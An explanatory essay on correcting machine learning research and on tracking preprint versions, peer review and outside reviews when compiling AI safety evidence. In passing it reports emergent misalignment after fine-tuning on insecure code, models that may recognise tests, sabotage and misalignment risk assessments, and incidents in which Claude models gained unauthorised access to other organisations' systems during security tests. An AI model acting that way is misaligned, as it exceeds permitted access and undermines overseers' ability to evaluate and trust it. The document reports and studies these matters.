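A flawed paper is hard to correct once a conference has accepted it. A journal can publish a correction or force a retraction. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editors who can remove a paper and no way to attach a correction to it. They argue that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR should each open a track for refutations and critiques, with its own reviewing standards and links from each critique to the paper it criticises.

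Their examples include papers that conferences had singled out for praise:

- An ICML 2022 award winner claimed that models could protect privacy by training on a condensed version of the data. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that the proof assumed something stronger than its own conclusion.
- An ICML 2023 award winner presented a way to train models without choosing a learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Orabona replied that the central idea was eight years old.
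- A *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their position developed representations like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and other researchers replied that the designers had built these in.

These accounts come from one side. Orabona and Schaeffer both co-wrote the position paper, and some of the critiques it cites are blog posts, social media threads or preprints, which may not have been peer-reviewed either. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it supports creating the track, where independent reviewers could judge such disputes.

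The argument over "model collapse" concerns an assumption rather than an error. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues warned that AI models would quickly get worse as they trained on the output of earlier models, and several conference papers gave the same warning. Critics, including some who also wrote the position paper, replied that these experiments trained each new model only on its predecessor's output, which assumes that developers would discard their existing internet data. When the critics mixed generated data with real data, the models got little or no worse.

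A much simpler problem than training a language model shows why the assumption matters. Suppose each "model" only estimates average sentence length from 1,000 examples. The first model uses human sentences, and its estimate has a random error with variance *v* (a measure of the error's typical size). It then generates 1,000 sentences whose average length matches its estimate, apart from chance, and the second model makes its estimate from those.

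If each model sees only its predecessor's sentences, every generation adds a new error of the same size, so the variance after *k* generations is *k* × *v*. After ten generations it is 10*v*, and it keeps growing. If each model instead sees every sentence so far, including the human ones, the newest batch is only one *k*th of the data. The new error is then *k* times smaller, and its variance is *k*² times smaller:

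variance after *k* generations = *v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

After ten generations this is 1.55*v*, and it can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, times *v*.

The *Nature* paper's warning is therefore sound for developers who discard their old data but much weaker for those who keep it. Reviewers could have checked every experiment without settling which practice is more realistic.

One objection to a refutations track is that conferences already publish important critiques and sometimes give them awards, as with a 2021 paper that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the older work or have ties to the people who wrote it. Another objection is that the track would attract nitpicking and personal attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues would require critiques to address a paper's central claims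 and would let the criticised authors respond.

Refutations can also be wrong. One group reported that a defence against adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) didn't work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues propose strict standards for refutations and perhaps several rounds of review. The reviewers would be the same volunteers who, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, have too little time to find deep flaws, but checking a specific accusation is easier than searching a whole paper for an unknown mistake.

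The NeurIPS 2026 call for reproducibility studies covers replications, including those done by AI tools, and stress tests of benchmarks. A paper about model collapse might not fit, because the critics dispute the assumption behind the original experiments, not whether the experiments can be repeated.

### Correction outside peer review

Authors can correct their work much faster if they control where it appears. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on the code-sharing site GitHub, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction.

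OpenAI attached a notice to each withdrawn paper explaining the gap. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page that collects several of the site's reports. In all, it changed or withdrew 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%, almost immediately. That figure reflects only errors found quickly, so it is a poor estimate of the total. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the site that he suspected more would turn up.

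An OpenAI spokesperson described correction as an iterative process in which the company fixes errors where it can and otherwise withdraws the paper. A group of professional mathematicians objected to the release itself, calling it a display of power rather than scholarship. Both statements appear in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The group's concern about the workload is reasonable, because 722 manuscripts would take outside experts a very long time to check.

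Journals can take months to retract flawed articles. In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its editors in which at least nine of the 31 references were wrong or nonexistent. The publisher retracted it on 12 November, Retraction Watch reports. In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a paper claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. The paper had hundreds of citations by the time the publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

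The comparison isn't quite fair to journals, because OpenAI was both author and publisher, and a sign error is unambiguous. A journal usually has to investigate someone else's work, ask the authors for an explanation and consider their reply. But a journal can also act when authors won't. A psychology journal retracted a 2026 paper on generative AI because its only author refused to share the data, whereas nobody could have forced OpenAI to withdraw anything.

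Outside readers can also raise concerns quickly when the work is famous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a set of mathematical results in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Within days, experts complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, as Scientific American reported.

Corrections to less prominent work are easy to miss. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned competitor, but reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it. A critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Most preprints attract even less scrutiny. More than a third of the unpublished papers that Lin and colleagues found had no citations.

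## Using preprints and published versions in evidence bases on AI safety

An evidence base is a collection of studies gathered and assessed by stated rules to answer a question. Compilers may cite hundreds of papers, too many to follow each one through review or catch every unannounced correction. They need rules about which sources to accept and a routine for noticing when a source has changed.

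### What AI safety evidence consists of

AI safety researchers and companies publish their findings in several forms:

- preprints, mostly on arXiv
- conference and journal papers
- system cards, which companies release with a new model to describe its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added
- risk reports, in which a company argues how much danger its models pose
- evaluators' reports, such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI
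- posts on company blogs and on forums such as LessWrong, which authors can usually edit after posting

Only the conference and journal papers routinely go through peer review.

The best-known attempt to bring this material together grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on research published before December 2025, with advice from more than 100 experts. The report has 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary with the same title. The first 154 break down as follows:

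| Source | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint servers (77 on arXiv, four elsewhere) | 81 | 53% |
| Journal articles | 22 | 14% |
| Conference papers and book chapters | 17 | 11% |
| System cards, reports and web pages from companies and other organisations | 32 | 21% |
| A textbook and a news article | 2 | 1% |

These make up about a tenth of the references and mostly support the opening chapter, on how AI systems work and what they can do. The chapters on risks may rely on a different mix of sources.

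The 53% also overstates the share of preprints that never passed review. Bengio and colleagues cite the arXiv copies of two papers that ICLR accepted, one that introduced the "attention" method in translation software and one that applied a similar design to images. They also cite an audit of the licences on AI training data twice, as a 2023 preprint and as a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with a slightly different title. The duplicate does no harm in a prose report, but anyone counting studies from the list would count the audit as two.

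Bengio and colleagues marked 58 of the 154 references with an asterisk to show that an AI company published the work or employed more than half of its authors. They did not mark which references were peer reviewed. Reviewers of the report's drafts included experts from governments, civil society and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They could object to a weak source if they noticed one, but nobody could expect them to review 1,451 sources in addition to the report.

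Peer review is also only one measure of how strong the evidence is. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence is robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future abilities it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A peer-reviewed paper about a hypothetical future system can be weaker evidence than an unreviewed count of real scams.

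### Exclude, include or label

Compilers can exclude preprints, include them on the same terms as published papers, or include them and record their status.

Excluding preprints is a simple rule. It assures readers that someone independent has read every study, and fewer entries will change later. But applied strictly, it would leave only 39 of the 154 references above, plus those arXiv papers that turn out to have a published version. The compilers would also have to drop most system cards and risk reports, because no conference or journal has reviewed them. These documents are often the only source on how a company tested a model before releasing it.

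The rule also delays the evidence. A compiler who accepted only journal articles and used Bengio and colleagues' December 2025 cutoff would have missed the emergent misalignment paper, because *Nature* published it the following month. The preprint had been public since February 2025, and a compiler who also accepted conference papers would have found the ICML version.

Including both preprints and published papers gives the most complete and up-to-date picture. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may adopt measures that don't work if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. Preprints shorten the wait, and they may also report results that reviewers find dull, such as a finding that a safety method made no difference.

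The drawback is that an abandoned draft counts as much as a paper that other teams have replicated. A study can also enter the collection more than once with different numbers. Oikonomidi and colleagues saw this in Covid-19 research, where a single study could have several sources reporting different evidence.

Labelling takes more work, but it lets readers apply either of the other rules themselves. The labels are useful only if someone acts on them, for instance by checking whether the answer changes when the preprints are excluded.

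### What happened when medical researchers pooled preprints

Medical researchers have combined preprints with peer-reviewed papers in meta-analyses of Covid-19 studies. These meta-analyses are weighted averages, in which more precise studies count for more. *Incorporating Preprints in Systematic Reviews* used 19 peer-reviewed papers and seven preprints on whether corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, affect the risk of dying from Covid-19. It gave each preprint a confidence score, then pooled the studies under four rules.

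The relative risk is the risk of death among treated patients divided by the risk among untreated patients, so a figure above 1 means that treated patients died at a higher rate. The last column applies each estimate to an imaginary group in which 20 of every 100 untreated patients die.

| Rule | Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) | Deaths per 100 treated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers only | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) | 22.0 |
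| All seven preprints added | 1.01 (0.84–1.22) | 20.2 |
| Only the three preprints with scores above a threshold added | 1.03 (0.83–1.27) | 20.6 |
| All seven added, weighted by their scores | 1.05 (0.85–1.30) | 21.0 |

All four intervals include 1, so under every rule the researchers would conclude that they can't tell from these studies whether the drugs help or harm. The choice of rule matters more to someone who looks only at the central estimates, because the apparent 10% increase in deaths almost disappears when the preprints are included. Adding all the preprints also narrowed the interval by about a quarter.

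Other meta-analyses had found that corticosteroids probably reduce deaths among severely ill patients, though some that pooled observational studies had not. In this case, including preprints moved the estimate towards the more favourable finding. The preprints alone gave a relative risk of 0.76, while the peer-reviewed papers alone pointed slightly the other way. The preprints' interval ran from 0.48 to 1.22, so the shift could easily be due to chance.

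In the corticosteroid example, the estimate changed because the researchers added studies. Comparisons of preprints with their published versions could not have predicted that, but they are more reassuring about whether numbers will change before publication. Besides their own results, Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 74 trials in which Zeraatkar and colleagues found no important disagreement between the first preprint and the article. They also cite an estimate that 58% of preprints later appear in a journal.

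Three years after the pandemic began, Brietzke, Gomes and colleagues were still discussing the question in *Should systematic reviews and meta-analyses include data from preprints?* (2023).

### Why the Covid-19 precedent may not carry over

The corticosteroid studies all examined whether patients who took the drugs were more or less likely to die. AI safety studies rarely share a question so exactly. For example, two teams may both report a "misalignment rate" but have tested different models with different prompts and judges.

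Even within one paper, an average can be meaningless, and it depends on which models the researchers chose. Betley and colleagues report emergent misalignment rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1. The average is 35%, which is not the rate of either model. Adding the smaller GPT-4o mini, which showed almost no misalignment, would lower the average to about 23% without changing the other two models' rates.

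Some AI safety research resembles a clinical trial. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with an AI model and without one, for example using only an internet search. If several teams tested the same model on the same task, the compilers of an evidence base could pool the results and compare rules for handling preprints, as the Covid-19 researchers did. But the teams would have to work quickly, because developers keep replacing the models.

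A drug stays the same while a paper about it is in review, but AI developers may release newer models in that time. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the month *Nature* received the emergent misalignment manuscript, and the published article calls it the most recent model. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If a paper on coding agents had spent that year in review, its results would have been accurate for older agents, which could reliably complete only tasks less than a third as long.

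An old result can be correct and still be a poor guide to current models. People compiling medical evidence mainly have to consider whether a preprint's numbers will hold up in peer review, but those compiling evidence on AI safety also have to consider whether the model studied is still in use.

The Covid-19 findings may not even apply to other medical research. Bai and colleagues warn that their results cover only randomised trials, and that authors, reviewers and readers may hold Covid-19 studies to a higher standard than others. Most AI safety papers have no registered plan and do not get the close attention that doctors worldwide gave to Covid-19 trials.

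### Tracking versions step by step

People compiling evidence on AI safety will often have to include unreviewed sources, so they need a record that stays useful when those sources are revised. A spreadsheet with one row per claim is enough, though a paper may need several rows.

1. **Record the version and its date.** For an arXiv paper, this means the version number as well as the year, because the plain link leads to whatever version is newest. Compilers should also note the type of document, whether reviewers have accepted it, and the period that its evidence covers. METR's report on four companies, for example, gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026.
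2. **Copy the claim with its model and test conditions.** The row should contain the authors' own sentence, the exact model, the training data, the questions, the format of the prompts and the method of judging the answers. A score without these details is hard to compare with anything. Betley and colleagues found that asking a fine-tuned model to answer in the form of Python code raised its rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had shown no misalignment with the original questions.
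3. **Check for a newer version.** Compilers can look at the arXiv history, the conference's website and the company's own pages. They should search by author as well as by title, because the emergent misalignment paper changed its title and DeepSeek's did too. It is worth checking once when adding the row and again just before finishing the synthesis.
4. **Compare results, framing and limitations.** If there is a newer version, compilers should find the same claim in it and note what changed and why. They should also look for limitations that are new, or that have gone.
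5. **Re-run the synthesis.** Compilers update the rows, then ask whether each conclusion still holds, and whether it would hold without the unreviewed sources.

The last step doesn't require pooling any numbers. A compiler can list the sources behind each conclusion, remove those that nobody has reviewed, and check how much support remains. The conclusion that training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment would keep its support from the ICML and *Nature* papers. The conclusion that training on medical or financial advice can have the same effect would lose much of its support, since the *Nature* paper cites preprints for it. The compiler can keep the second conclusion but should tell readers that much of its support is unreviewed.

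At ten minutes per source, one person would need about six weeks of full-time work to check 1,451 references once. Compilers with less time could check only the sources behind their main conclusions, especially where a conclusion rests on one or two papers.

The reason for a change determines what to do with the old number. Earlier examples, including the invented TallyBench benchmark, cover the main cases:

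| Why the number changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The authors fixed an error | One model's TallyBench score rises from 52% to 58% after a script stops cutting off tables | Replace the old number and log a correction |
| The authors changed the test | The best TallyBench score rises from 71% to 74% after the authors drop 60 ambiguous questions | Use the new number and note the new set of questions |
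| The authors tested another model | Emergent misalignment reaches about 50% with GPT-4.1 | Keep the old row and add a new one |
| The authors don't explain | R1-Zero's score on a mathematics exam rises from 71.0% to 77.9% | Keep both numbers and ask the authors |

### One entry worked through

Suppose someone compiling an evidence base read the emergent misalignment preprint in March 2025 and wrote "Misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code: 20%". In January 2026, they see "as many as 50% of cases" in the abstract of the *Nature* article and change 20 to 50, with the note "corrected after peer review".

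Both the note and the new number are wrong, because the 50% is for GPT-4.1, which the preprint didn't cover. Someone later studying how review changes AI safety papers might conclude from the log that the preprint had understated the effect by more than half.

A row that included the model's name would have prevented this, because the compiler would have looked for GPT-4o in the article:

| Model | Rate of misaligned answers | February 2025 preprint | January 2026 article | Log entry |
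|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 20% | Reported | Reported, unchanged | Result confirmed in the published version |
| GPT-4.1 | About 50% | Not tested | Reported | New model |

The rows still need the test conditions from step 2. For GPT-4o, these are 6,000 examples of insecure code, eight selected questions, and another copy of GPT-4o as the judge.

Compilers could also record, as a separate claim, the trend towards more misalignment in newer, more capable models. This trend might matter more than either percentage to someone assessing future risks, but it is also the claim most likely to go out of date, because a newer model might not follow it.

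### Summaries that rely on abstracts

The abstract of the *Nature* article names two models, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and then gives a figure of 50%. That figure is for GPT-4.1, which appears only in the main text. A person or AI tool that reads only the abstract could easily attribute it to GPT-4o.

Compilers of evidence bases increasingly use AI tools to find and summarise papers, and many of these tools may have only the abstract, because publishers charge for the full text or restrict its use. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, examined whether abstracts state findings more strongly than the rest of the paper. He gave articles from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. For each article, the model identified the main result and scored,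 from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

The model returned all three scores for 14,149 articles. In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion, where authors tend to consider other explanations. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. The strongest claims were in the abstract in some journals and in the conclusions in others, so reading the conclusions as well as the abstract wouldn't always help.

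Thelwall reasonably chose not to compare the model's scores with human judgements, because he wanted to know how a model would interpret the text. But he didn't test the risk named in the paper's title. The model always had the whole article, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that had read only the abstract would give users a more confident answer. He also used one model and articles from one publisher. The closest journal to machine learning was *Electronics*, where only 37% of the sampled articles had scores for all three sections.

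ArXiv papers are free to read in full, so people compiling evidence on AI safety should make sure their tools open the full paper instead of stopping at the search result. With long company reports, a tool may similarly read the executive summary and skip the limitations much further on. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misalignment lists four limitations after about 50 pages of argument. One is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

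A simple way to check a number is to ask the tool for the sentence in the body of the paper that contains both the number and the model's name. If the tool can't find one, a person should read the paper.

### Outside review of company reports

No journal has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but outside reviewers have. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might act against their developers' wishes in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, so readers could compare the argument with the criticism, as they can with *Nature*'s referee reports. However, no outside editor decided whether the report was good enough to publish.

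Risk reports have versions too. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, though perhaps with different wording. The public therefore couldn't initially read the version that the second review described. A compiler who cites such a review should record which version of the report METR reviewed.

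In its next three reviews, METR assessed sections of Anthropic's broader risk reports:

| Date of review | Section | What METR could use | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | The report doesn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk is very low |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
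| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Anthropic's private version and extensive other data | The risk was low, but models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR also published the May review in two versions, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. According to the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's claim covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. A row that said only "Anthropic's models pose very low risk, February 2026" would therefore be too broad.

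The October review shows why a compiler should record a reviewer's reasons as well as the verdict. Reviewing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If an evidence table said only that an outside reviewer agreed, readers might assume that the conclusion would hold for the next model, even though an argument based on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable release.

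Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions. METR described the review as fairly lightweight, since it relied on a single document, and expected different terms for later work.

METR had much more access for its November reviews, and Anthropic redacted much more. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models of 15 July. It accompanied METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main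 conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. They can check more of the October review's reasoning against a public document, but METR knew more in November. Neither review is better evidence in every respect, so anyone compiling an evidence base should record what the reviewers saw, what the company could remove and what it did remove. METR opens its reviews with a summary of redactions, which helps. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

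A column that records only whether a source is peer reviewed would put these risk reports in the same category as an anonymous forum post. A third option, such as "reviewed by an outside evaluator" with a link to the review, would be fairer. The label shouldn't imply approval, since METR found the February argument inadequate.

Thresholds need the same care as scores. In the August report, Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. Anyone comparing the two reports should check whether a model's status changed because the model improved or because Anthropic changed the threshold.

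Preparing for outside scrutiny can also turn up errors. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner company had built the tests, and a mistake in the setup had connected the models to the real internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

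Anyone compiling an evidence base who logged three incidents in July should change the entry to four. This change is a correction, unlike the 50% for GPT-4.1, because the fourth incident had already happened when Anthropic published the first count.
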